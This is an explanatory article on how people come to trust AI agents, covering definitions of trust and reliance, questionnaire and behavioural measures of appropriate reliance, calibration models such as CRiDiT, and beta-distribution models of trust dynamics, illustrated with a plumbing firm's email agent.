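# Trust between people and AI agents: how interaction, observation and explanation create it, and how it is measured and calibrated

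## What does it mean to trust an artificial agent?

An artificial agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. Examples include robots, ships' autopilots, and language-model assistants that search files, fill in forms and write to people on a user's behalf. Trusting such an agent means being willing to depend on it for something that matters, even though it could fail. Researchers first studied trust between people, then pilots' and plant operators' trust in automated controls, and later trust in AI. They still disagree about some of the basics, including whether "trust" is the right word when the trusted party is a machine.

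An office manager at a plumbing firm uses an agent to draft replies to customers. For a month she has read every draft before it went out, and now she is considering letting the agent send replies without her approval. Trust is her willingness to do so. Trustworthiness is how far the agent deserves that trust, given how well it would handle the correspondence. Reliance is letting the agent send the replies and no longer checking them, which anyone can observe whatever attitude lies behind it.

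Trust and reliance don't always go together. She may trust the agent but keep reading drafts because the owner insists on it. Or she may turn the setting on without trusting the agent at all, because four hundred messages are waiting. Overreliance is following an agent when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both have long been documented in older automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which many AI researchers take their definition of trust, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. It also mentions paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost any benefit the machines could have brought.

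### Two definitions

The other standard definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which distinguishes trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it. Mayer and colleagues also treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking a risk. By that standard, the manager at the plumbing firm hardly acted on trust during the month of reading every draft, however warmly the manager felt about the software.

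In their model a person acts on trust when it exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. That would explain why the manager might let the agent confirm appointments and still refuse to let it quote prices. Trust itself grows out of her general propensity to trust, together with three qualities she perceives in the other party:

- Ability: the skills that count in a particular domain. A fine technician may be hopeless with an important customer.
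- Benevolence: a wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity: adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

A lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. A well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company can damage a protégé's career. If the protégé confides a mistake, a brilliant, upright mentor with no attachment to the protégé may use that information in whatever way most helps the company. Mayer and colleagues also insist that the question "Do you trust them?" must specify "to do what?", since ability at one task is poor evidence of ability at another.

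Lee and See, writing for engineers, define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an "agent" can be a machine or a person. They call trust an attitude rather than a willingness because they draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and still not use it, because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Willingness in Mayer's sense is a step closer to intention. Both definitions distinguish trust from the act of relying, and any attempt to measure trust has to do the same.

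### What carries over to software

Lee and See matched Mayer's three qualities with three kinds of information about a machine. Performance, which corresponds to ability, is what the machine does and how reliably. Process, which corresponds to integrity, is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose, which corresponds to benevolence, is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within their intent. The manager would want to know whether the agent has answered customers correctly, whether it looks prices up or makes them up, and whether its designers intended it to answer customers unsupervised.

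*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) finds that ability translates fairly well into functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". Lee and See had earlier noted that automation has no intentions of its own, while loyalty and goodwill are the most central elements of trust between people. They therefore treated a machine as embodying the intentions of its designers. On this view, asking whether the email agent is benevolent means asking about the company that sells it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) draws a sharper distinction, classing trust that rests on the developer as trust between people, by proxy.

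Integrity seems to apply to artificial agents better than benevolence does. Mayer and colleagues judged it partly by whether a party's actions match its words, and a user can apply that test to any agent that writes. If the email agent says it will only quote from the price list, the manager can check its emails against the list without having to decide whether the agent has principles.

Trust in an artificial agent also lacks the symmetry of trust between two people, who each know that the other is forming a view of them. In an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), described by Lee and See, participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they believed was a human operator. The same controller did the work in both conditions. When participants thought they were dealing with a person, they delegated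 more if they believed that they themselves came across as untrustworthy. With the automation, this belief made no difference. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as their own when the partner is a machine. The pump controller never spoke, though, and people may well respond differently to an agent that converses.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

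Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's trustworthiness, task by task. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts a mediocre agent about as much as an excellent one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose the email agent is nearly perfect with appointments and poor with complaints, and the manager trusts it moderately with everything. Her trust is about right on average, but too low for appointments and too high for complaints. If the vendor swaps the underlying model overnight, the trust she built on last month's drafts may also no longer match what the agent can do.

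A review by Jonker, Tielman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found no single definition of appropriate trust in AI. There is also a case against making calibration the goal.

Jacovi and colleagues consider where trust comes from as well as how high it is. On their account, all trust in AI concerns a contract, meaning some behaviour that the user expects the system to keep up, such as answering accurately or never giving out a customer's address. A person trusts the system with a contract if she believes it can keep that contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether her trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping the contract. In their example of unwarranted trust, a user trusts a system because of its polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to produce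 both good interfaces and good models, but this user would trust the system just as much after someone degraded the model.

Trust can therefore be unwarranted even if the agent never lets the person down. If the manager trusts the agent because it writes courteously, the trust does no harm until the agent becomes less accurate while remaining courteous. This is a reason to distinguish warranted trust from calibrated trust, which Jacovi and colleagues treat as much the same thing. Trust can match an agent's accuracy today without changing when the accuracy does. Language-model agents make the problem worse. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of competence, so people's usual cues to ability and goodwill are of little use.

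The causal definition is much easier to justify for a credit-scoring model than for a general-purpose agent. Jacovi and colleagues adopted it because, they argued, an AI system has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. But when nobody has fully listed a general-purpose agent's capabilities, whether it is "capable of keeping the contract" may have no definite answer unless the contract is very narrow.

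### Trust, or only reliance?

Philosophers use "reliance" a little differently, to mean acting on the supposition that something will happen. Annette Baier contrasted it with trust in 1986, using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who treated his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Katherine Hawley later explained the difference in terms of commitment. On her definition, to trust someone with a task is to believe that they are committed to it and to rely on them to honour that commitment. A climber relies on her rope but does not trust it in this sense, so she would not be betrayed if it snapped.

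The case against trusting machines is that trust needs a party with motives or obligations. A machine has neither, so people can only rely on it. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) apply this distinction between trust and reliance to two current plans for safe AI, without taking a stand on whether an AI system could ever be a person. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude discusses Claude much as if it were a person and makes honesty central to its character, which is at least consistent. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" depends both on preventing the system from having agency and on honesty. *Honesty and Its Limits* argues that a safety argument cannot use both, because a system without agency may be reliable, as a calculator is, but only a party that one could trust can be honest. Simion and Kelp (2023), whose dissent the paper notes, define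 trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an artefact has obligations of a kind because its functions bring norms with them. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool's norms amount to commitments.

A rival tradition starts from the party doing the trusting. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) objected that economists and game theorists had reduced trust to a mere quantity. It described trust instead as a structure of beliefs and goals that requires the trusting party to have a theory of the other's mind. *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (Durante, 2010) sets out this structure. The trustor has a goal and believes that the other party is competent to achieve it, willing and ready to do so, and steady enough to finish. She also believes that she needs or prefers to depend on that party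 and that circumstances will not get in the way. These beliefs lead her to decide to rely on the other party and then to delegate. Crucially, she attributes the expected success to the other party's internal qualities, which a forecast from past frequencies does not do.

Durante argues that such qualities need not be peculiar to human beings, and that dealings with autonomous agents always involve some uncertainty, which leaves a role for trust. Steve Marsh, in *The Elephant in the Room*, requires even less of the trustee, which need not know that anyone trusts it. Marsh's examples include horses and dogs. Marsh also thinks the objection comes too late, since people treat technology as a social actor whatever anyone advises. In experiments by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves in the 1990s, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the ratings on that computer than on a different one.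 Similarly, Jacovi and colleagues preferred "trust" to "reliance" because users attribute intent to AI models. Even Mayer's definition, which refers to a party that acts "with volition", requires only that the trustor perceive the party as acting that way.

This reply shows that the manager can be in a state with nearly all the components of trust, but not that the state is appropriate. A critic can accept that she holds every belief on the list and still say that her belief in the agent's willingness is false or only a figure of speech. The fact that people attribute intentions to machines is even weaker evidence that the state is appropriate, since they do this even with printers. The remaining dispute is mostly about what she may demand after a failure. If the agent sends one customer's complaint to another customer, she can hold its maker or herself accountable, but it is hard to see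 what holding the agent accountable would involve.

Researchers can study how trust rises and falls without deciding whether a machine can betray someone. They can, for example, separate what a machine observably does from the intentions people attribute to it, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) do in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They can also study the uneven obligations that the paper notes may arise, where people expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return. Whether or not machines can betray people, people can be willing to depend on something that could fail, and that willingness can be well or badly founded.

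### Three sources of trust

People come to trust AI agents by interacting with them, observing them and considering their explanations, each of which provides a different kind of evidence.

Interaction gives the manager a record of outcomes on her own tasks, with her own customers at stake. In Mayer's model, each outcome updates her view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. But she has to take the risk before she has the evidence, and Mayer and colleagues concede that early trust can resemble blind faith. The record is also only as good as her ground-truth feedback, meaning whether she learns afterwards what the right answer or the real outcome was. For example, a customer who was offended by a reply and went to another plumber will probably not tell her.

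Observation means gathering evidence about behaviour without depending on the agent, for example by reading its drafts, going through a log of its actions or looking at its results on a set of test cases. This is safer than depending on the agent, and it can cover situations she has not met yet. Jacovi and colleagues call all trust that rests on behaviour *extrinsic*, whether or not the person had anything at stake while gathering the evidence, and they describe it as in essence trust in the evaluation. The cases she observed have to resemble the cases to come, so drafts from a quiet June may be a poor guide to how the agent will handle burst pipes in January.

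An explanation gives evidence about how the agent reached a decision, such as why it offered one customer a discount and refused another. What Jacovi and colleagues call *intrinsic* trust arises when the user understands the system's true reasoning and finds that it matches her idea of how such reasoning should go. They imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A user can't tell from that score when to follow the classifier, but she can once an explanation reveals which kinds of case it gets right. A layman who doesn't know what good reasoning in the field looks like gains nothing, even from a model simple enough to read. And when the agent writes the explanation itself, the manager has one more piece of the agent's output to judge. Marsh doubts that understanding a system leads to trust in it, arguing that the better people can predict or control a system,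 the less they need to trust it.

### From one agent to a network

Mayer's model covers one party trusting one other, in one direction. An agent at work usually has more company than that. A human-agent network is a group of people and agents linked by advice, delegation or shared work, in which each may rely on several others. Durante sorts the links by who trusts whom, with people and agents on either end, and the plumbing firm could easily contain every kind:

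- Person to agent: the manager lets the agent send replies.
- Agent to person: a plumber tells the agent to promise a refund, and the agent has to judge whether he has the authority and the facts. Its estimate of how far it can rely on him is artificial trust.
- Agent to agent: the email agent takes free dates from a scheduling agent. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives ChatDev and MetaGPT as examples from programming, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input with limited checking of its meaning in between.
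- Person to person, about an agent: a friend at another firm tells the manager that the same product has behaved well for a year. Reports like this one build a reputation, an estimate of trustworthiness at second hand. It can mislead. In a study that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the effect.

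The links also combine, and a failure may harm someone who is not involved in most of them. If the scheduling agent supplies a wrong date and the email agent passes it on, the customer who stays home waiting for a plumber has trusted only the firm.

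## How is trust in an agent measured?

Trust is a willingness, so nobody can observe it directly. Researchers either ask people how much they trust an agent or infer it from what they do, and the two methods often give different results. The manager at the plumbing firm might rate her trust in her email agent at three out of seven and still send nearly every draft it writes. Neither measure shows whether her trust is well placed, because that depends on which drafts were good.

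### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive".

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, based the statements on ordinary usage, whereas earlier questionnaires had each followed some theorist's idea of trust. Participants judged words and did not rate any actual machine. First, 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Thirty people then compared the 30 strongest words in pairs, judging how similar they were. The researchers grouped the words that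 people found similar and wrote statements to match, so "sneaky" and "steal" became a statement about underhanded behaviour.

Whether to score the scale as one number or two depends on whether trust and distrust are opposites. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one dimension because the words people most linked to trust were the ones they least linked to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). But a person's view of a particular system can be mixed. The manager may be confident in her agent's spelling and suspicious of its promises. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested this with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car. Some saw the chatbot answer correctly and others saw it claim that 50 is bigger than 5000. A model with separate trust and distrust scores fitted their ratings clearly better than a single score did, although one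 of the three fit measures still fell short of the usual standard. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original form skews answers towards the positive end, so it is safer to compare two groups' scores than to read a 5 as "fairly trusting".

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath and colleagues, 2025), people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly, and they rated the good performers much higher on the scale. People who generally trusted machines gave higher ratings, but ratings were mostly unrelated to how much people trusted other people. The paper also cuts the scale from twelve items to three, so that people can answer it repeatedly during a task. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) words the three items as "I could trust the AI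 tool", "I was confident in the AI tool" and "The AI tool was reliable".

Newer scales include content that wasn't needed to measure trust in autopilots. An eleven-item Trust in AI Scale by Choung and colleagues (2023) starts from Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity but gives only two scores, "functionality trust" for ability and "human-like trust" for the other two combined. When *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried to measure benevolence and integrity separately, people's ratings of the two correlated at 0.966. People apparently don't distinguish an AI system's benevolence from its integrity, perhaps because neither idea fits software very well. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) assembled 63 candidate items for a new scale, including some about emotional trust taken from a 1982 questionnaire on trust in particular people. A 2021 review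 cited by McGrath and colleagues counted 30 scales for trust in technology, in addition to many single questions that researchers had made up for one study.

A single global score can hide which tasks a person trusts an agent to do. The manager who trusts her agent with appointments but not with complaints may get the same average as someone who trusts it moderately with both. The score can also mix parts of trust that affect behaviour with parts that don't. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to an AI. Of the several kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest. An average of all the kinds would have hidden which one predicted reliance. Most importantly, a score contains no information about the agent. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for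 competent AI use, concludes that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment.

Timing is another difficulty. Most studies measure trust once, at the end, when participants may be remembering the last few minutes rather than the whole session. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people instead reported their trust after each of 40 trials. The two methods can give different results. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), average ratings during the task correlated with a questionnaire afterwards when the partner was a robot (0.40), but not when it was an AI system without a body (−0.11). The experiment was small, and the ratings and the questionnaire used different questions, but the result is a reason not to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

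### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Behavioural measures usually use the judge-advisor system, a design from research into human advice. A person makes a decision, sees the advice, and then decides again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found this two-step procedure in 20.

Suppose the manager sorts 100 customer messages into urgent and not urgent, then sees how the agent sorted them and can change her answers. Her first answers match the agent's on 40 messages and differ on 60. She switches to the agent's answer on 42 of those 60 and keeps the rest of her answers.

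Her *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the agent's, is 82 out of 100, or 82%. Her *switching rate*, the share of decisions she changed after seeing the advice, is 42%. Some studies, such as *Adjust for Trust* (2025), count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, which makes her switching rate 42 out of 60, or 70%. The same 100 decisions produce three different figures, so a reported percentage is of little use without its denominator. The agreement rate is the least informative because it includes the 40 messages on which she agreed with the agent before seeing its advice.

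For numerical judgments, researchers can measure how far a person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the manager thinks a boiler replacement will take 6 hours, the agent estimates 10, and she settles on 7, the weight of advice is (7 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 that she adopted the agent's estimate. The formula is undefined when the two initial estimates are the same, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme values when they are close. If the agent had estimated 6.1 hours and she had settled on 6.5, the weight of advice would be 5.

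A weakness of all these measures is that they don't take the right answer into account. The manager's weight of advice is 0.25 however long the boiler takes. If it takes 6 hours, her first estimate was exactly right and the agent's advice made it worse. If it takes 12, she should have moved much further.

### The investment game

Economists observe trust differently, using the investment game, or "trust game", which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. The first player receives some money, say $10, and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the second player then decides how much, if any, to return. If she sends $6, he receives $18. She ends with $13 if he returns half of that, and with $4 if he returns nothing.

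The amount the first player sends measures her trust, and the share the second player returns measures his trustworthiness. This is close to Mayer's definition, since she has something to lose and cannot control the other player. But she may also send money for reasons other than trust, such as generosity or enjoyment of a gamble. To separate these motives, an experimenter can offer the same person a lottery with similar odds, or let her give money away with no chance of a return.

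When the second player is an artificial agent, the game measures whether people expect it to treat them fairly, not whether they think it is competent, since returning money takes no skill. Someone might send all $10 to an agent whose medical advice she would never follow. Software also has no use for money, so the amount people send may depend on who they imagine keeps whatever isn't returned. The game suits research on cooperation and bargaining with agents much better than research on advice.

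### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, bring the right answer into the measurement. They look only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which she switched to the correct answer.
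- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which she kept her correct answer.

With two possible answers, every disagreement is one or the other. Suppose the agent was right about 40 of the 60 disputed messages and wrong about 20. The manager switched on 30 of the 40, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. She held her ground on 8 of the 20, which gives a relative self-reliance of 8/20 = 0.40. On the other 12 she abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Now imagine a colleague who worked through the same messages, started with the same answers and judged the advice much better:

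| | Switched when the agent was right (of 40) | Switched when the agent was wrong (of 20) | Followed the agent overall | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 30 | 12 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Colleague | 40 | 2 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Both followed the agent in 70% of disagreements, and that figure completely hides the manager's overreliance.

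The two rates have to be read together. A person who never changes her mind has a relative self-reliance of 1 and a relative AI reliance of 0, and someone who always switches to the AI's advice has the reverse. Someone who switches at random 30% of the time has a relative AI reliance of about 0.30 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.70. The two rates add up to 1 in all these cases, so the amount above 1 indicates how well a person tells good advice from bad. The manager's rates add up to 1.15 and her colleague's to 1.90.

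Schemmer and colleagues tried out their measure in an experiment with 200 people. Each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance 72%. These participants switched in 30% of cases when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly stuck to their first answer and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise. With highlighting, participants distinguished a little better, switching in 39% and 31% of cases.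 The rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than on its own.

The task was hard, as people did little better than chance before they saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest the two-step design as a possible reason for the low relative AI reliance, because people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up than people who see the advice straight away. They therefore describe the measure as an approximation of how people behave outside the laboratory.

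Their two rates also leave out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. This is often sensible, because when a person keeps an answer the AI agrees with, nobody can tell whether she is relying on the AI or on herself. An older method, which compares only the advice and the final answer, counts such cases as overreliance if the shared answer is wrong. Suppose the manager and the agent were both wrong about 10 of the 40 messages on which they agreed. By the older method, she ended up with the agent's wrong answer in 22 of 30 cases (73%), compared with 12 of 20 (60%) by Schemmer's. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each of these two methods and two using a third, which names each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. Figures for "overreliance" from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

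### Calibration as a gap

If calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness, it is natural to put a number on each and subtract. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this while a person is using it. The name stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. At each step *t* the software calculates

Δ*t* = *Ht* − *Mt*

where *H* is an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. A threshold τ then sorts the result into three states. If the gap is no bigger than τ in either direction, trust counts as well calibrated. If Δ is above τ the person is over-trusting, and if it is below −τ she is under-trusting. The threshold should be tighter where mistakes cost more, so Ding and colleagues used 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

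The software estimates human trust, *H*, from a questionnaire that the participant completes after each response. She accepts or rejects the response and rates its reliability and predictability, her own confidence and how critical the task is. The software turns her decision and her ratings into two opinions, each divided into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It then combines them, giving a weight of about 85% to the decision and 15% to the ratings. *H* is the combined opinion's belief plus a share of its uncertainty.

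The estimate of trustworthiness, *M*, starts from the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A hidden observer then watches the session, injects flaws and corrections, and enters evidence. Each item of evidence is positive or negative and has a severity between 0 and 1. Dempster–Shafer theory combines the evidence and divides it between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". *M* is the trustworthy part plus half of the undecided part. The opening values were 0.85 trustworthy, 0 untrustworthy and 0.15 undecided, so *M* started at 0.85 + 0.075 = 0.925.

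Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. One of them, a newcomer to legal work, started with an *H* of 0.658, while *M* was 0.925. The gap was −0.267, so she counted as under-trusting before she had seen any answers. By the fourth step, *H* had risen to 0.876. Then the observer recorded a second flaw and *M* fell to 0.492, making the gap +0.384, the largest of the session. A step later, *H* dropped to 0.650 and the gap shrank to +0.158.

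Much of this results from how the software works. All fifteen sessions began in under-trust because *M* started so high, and a score on a general exam is weak evidence of competence in employment law. The large gap at the fifth step arose because the software lowers *M* before the participant has seen the flawed response and can react to it. Ding and colleagues point out both problems. They also acknowledge that they chose the weights for evidence by trial and error, and that *M* reflects an observer's judgments rather than a measurement of the answers' quality. If a participant spots a mistake that the observer missed and trusts the chatbot less as a result, the software records her as miscalibrated. Participants could also see the estimates on screen, which may have influenced their trust.

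A gap of 0.06 between the two scores has a clear meaning only if 0.7 on the human scale represents the same thing as 0.7 on the machine scale, and nothing in the construction guarantees that. This problem is easy to avoid on a narrow task. The manager could guess how many of the agent's next 100 replies will quote the right price, and someone could count how many do. If she guesses 90 and the count is 75, her trust on this point is 15 replies too high. There is no equally obvious unit for an agent with many different duties, but the designers of a testbed like CRiDiT at least have to state their assumptions.

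### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both whether people followed an AI model's advice and how likely they said they would be to follow it. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's original answer, and 61% of the group changed their answer. Afterwards, the same group rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7.

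This is partly because the students had been very unsure about the fifth question. By the researchers' estimate, about 40% across all groups would have switched by chance. In the fourth conversation, about a question they had felt confident on, only 35% of those who disagreed with the model gave in. Following the model still wasn't sensible, because if an adviser has been wrong every time, that is a good reason to choose the other answer on a two-option question. The students' trust ratings put the three models in the right order but were a very poor guide to how many students would follow each one. Students gave 4.1 to a model that had always been right and 3.9 to one that had been right half the time, and they followed those models in the fifth conversation in 95% and 80% of cases.

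Across individuals, the link between trust and reliance is usually weak to moderate. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed earlier work on automation and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust questionnaire scores and following an AI's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it heavily. Social barriers kept them from going to human experts, whom they trusted more.

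The kind of trust researchers ask about, and when they ask, may matter. According to *Adjust for Trust*, earlier studies found that people's general propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI. Its first experiment instead compares the trust a person reports after one decision with whether she switches to the AI's answer when she disagrees with it on the next decision. This rating is much closer in time to the behaviour than one taken at the end of a session.

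Asking people whether they intend to use a system can't replace measuring whether they do. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, trust scores and a few background variables explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use a system. But the participants had only read a description of it, and they rated statements like "I would follow the system's recommendation" directly after rating their trust. People tend to answer consistently within a questionnaire, which may have strengthened the link between trust and intention.

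Even where stated trust predicts behaviour, it predicts both good and bad reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its correct advice and slightly less likely to resist its wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* similarly hypothesises that high trust goes with overreliance and low trust with underreliance. Behaviour can also change when trust ratings barely differ. Highlighting the influential words raised relative AI reliance by nine percentage points, but average trust in the two groups was 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

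### What a study has to record

A sound study therefore needs to record at least four things about every decision: the person's answer before she saw the advice, the advice, her final answer and the correct answer. Researchers can use these to calculate agreement, switching and Schemmer's two rates, with or without the cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice. They need the first answer to tell whether the advice persuaded her or she already agreed with it, and the correct answer to tell whether she was right to follow or reject it.

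The record should also include her confidence in her first answer, because the students in Jones and colleagues' study gave way much more readily when they were unsure. It also needs to show whether and when she learned the correct answer. Questions about trust should name a task, come close to the decisions they are meant to explain, and cover competence and goodwill separately. Some researchers also ask whether people later regret a decision, which is different from whether it was correct.

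The choice of participants also matters. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often doing tasks unrelated to their work, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Such experiments can compare two ways of presenting advice, but they are weaker evidence of how an experienced office manager treats an agent that writes to her customers.

When an agent acts by itself, researchers may have no first answer from the person to record. Once the manager lets the email agent send replies, she no longer forms her own view of each one. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing answers with a model of how people decide without help, which is possible for hotel reviews but would be hard for a plumbing firm's emails. Researchers can still record which replies she opened and what she checked. Checking can be a sign of distrust, as it was for one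 participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, who said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Somebody independent would then have to judge a sample of the replies, including some she never opened, because she relied on the agent most for those.

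## How does trust form through repeated interaction?

Each time the manager at the plumbing firm learns how one of her agent's replies turned out, she has one more piece of evidence about the agent. A simple model of trust treats this as counting. If the agent has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, her estimate of the chance that it will succeed next time is

estimate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

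This is the beta estimate, named after the beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe uncertainty about a probability. The added numbers represent one imagined success and one imagined failure before the first reply, so her estimate starts at 1/2. A single good reply raises it to 2/3, rather than the 100% it would be without the added numbers. After 8 good replies and 2 bad ones, her estimate is 9/12 = 0.75.

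The same outcome changes the estimate less as the record grows. A third failure after those ten replies would lower it from 0.75 to 0.69. After 80 good replies and 20 bad ones, another failure would lower it by less than 0.01.

People may also count failures more heavily than successes. If the manager counts each failure three times, her 2 failures become 6, and the estimate is (8 + 1) / (8 + 6 + 2) = 9/16, or about 0.56. This is too low as a forecast, since the agent has been right eight times in ten, but it may be a sensible way to decide whether to rely on the agent. If a bad reply costs the firm three times what a good one saves, the weighted estimate is above one half exactly when the good replies have saved more in total than the bad ones have cost.

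### How trust moves from one outcome to the next

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this kind of counting into a model of individual people. Each person has four numbers of her own: the imaginary successes α and failures β that she starts with, and the weights *w*ₛ and *w*f that she gives to each real success and failure. Her predicted trust is then

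trust = (α + *s* × *w*ₛ) / (α + *s* × *w*ₛ + β + *f* × *w*f)

If all four numbers are 1, this is the beta estimate. Guo and Yang chose this form because it fits three findings from earlier research on automation. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust the moment before, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilises as people gain experience with the same machine. The model leaves out anything an agent does after a failure, such as apologising. Reputation systems, which pool reports from many people, can use the same kind of count. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of people and robots, draws on one such system.

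The data came from 39 people who each worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials over about an hour. The drones flagged possible threats and were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants also had to steer the drones and could look at only one of the two displays at a time. They rated their trust after every trial. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the drones' record, that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, and the data from the other 38 people. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

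For most participants, the fitted weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes. This is better evidence of a bias against failures than the size of the drops alone, because when trust is already high, a failure lowers it more than a success raises it even if both have the same weight. From the manager's 0.75, one more success would raise the plain beta estimate to 0.77, while one more failure would lower it to 0.69, a change three times as large.

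Extra weight on failures has a lasting effect. In Guo and Yang's model, trust in an agent with constant reliability *r* eventually settles at

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*f)

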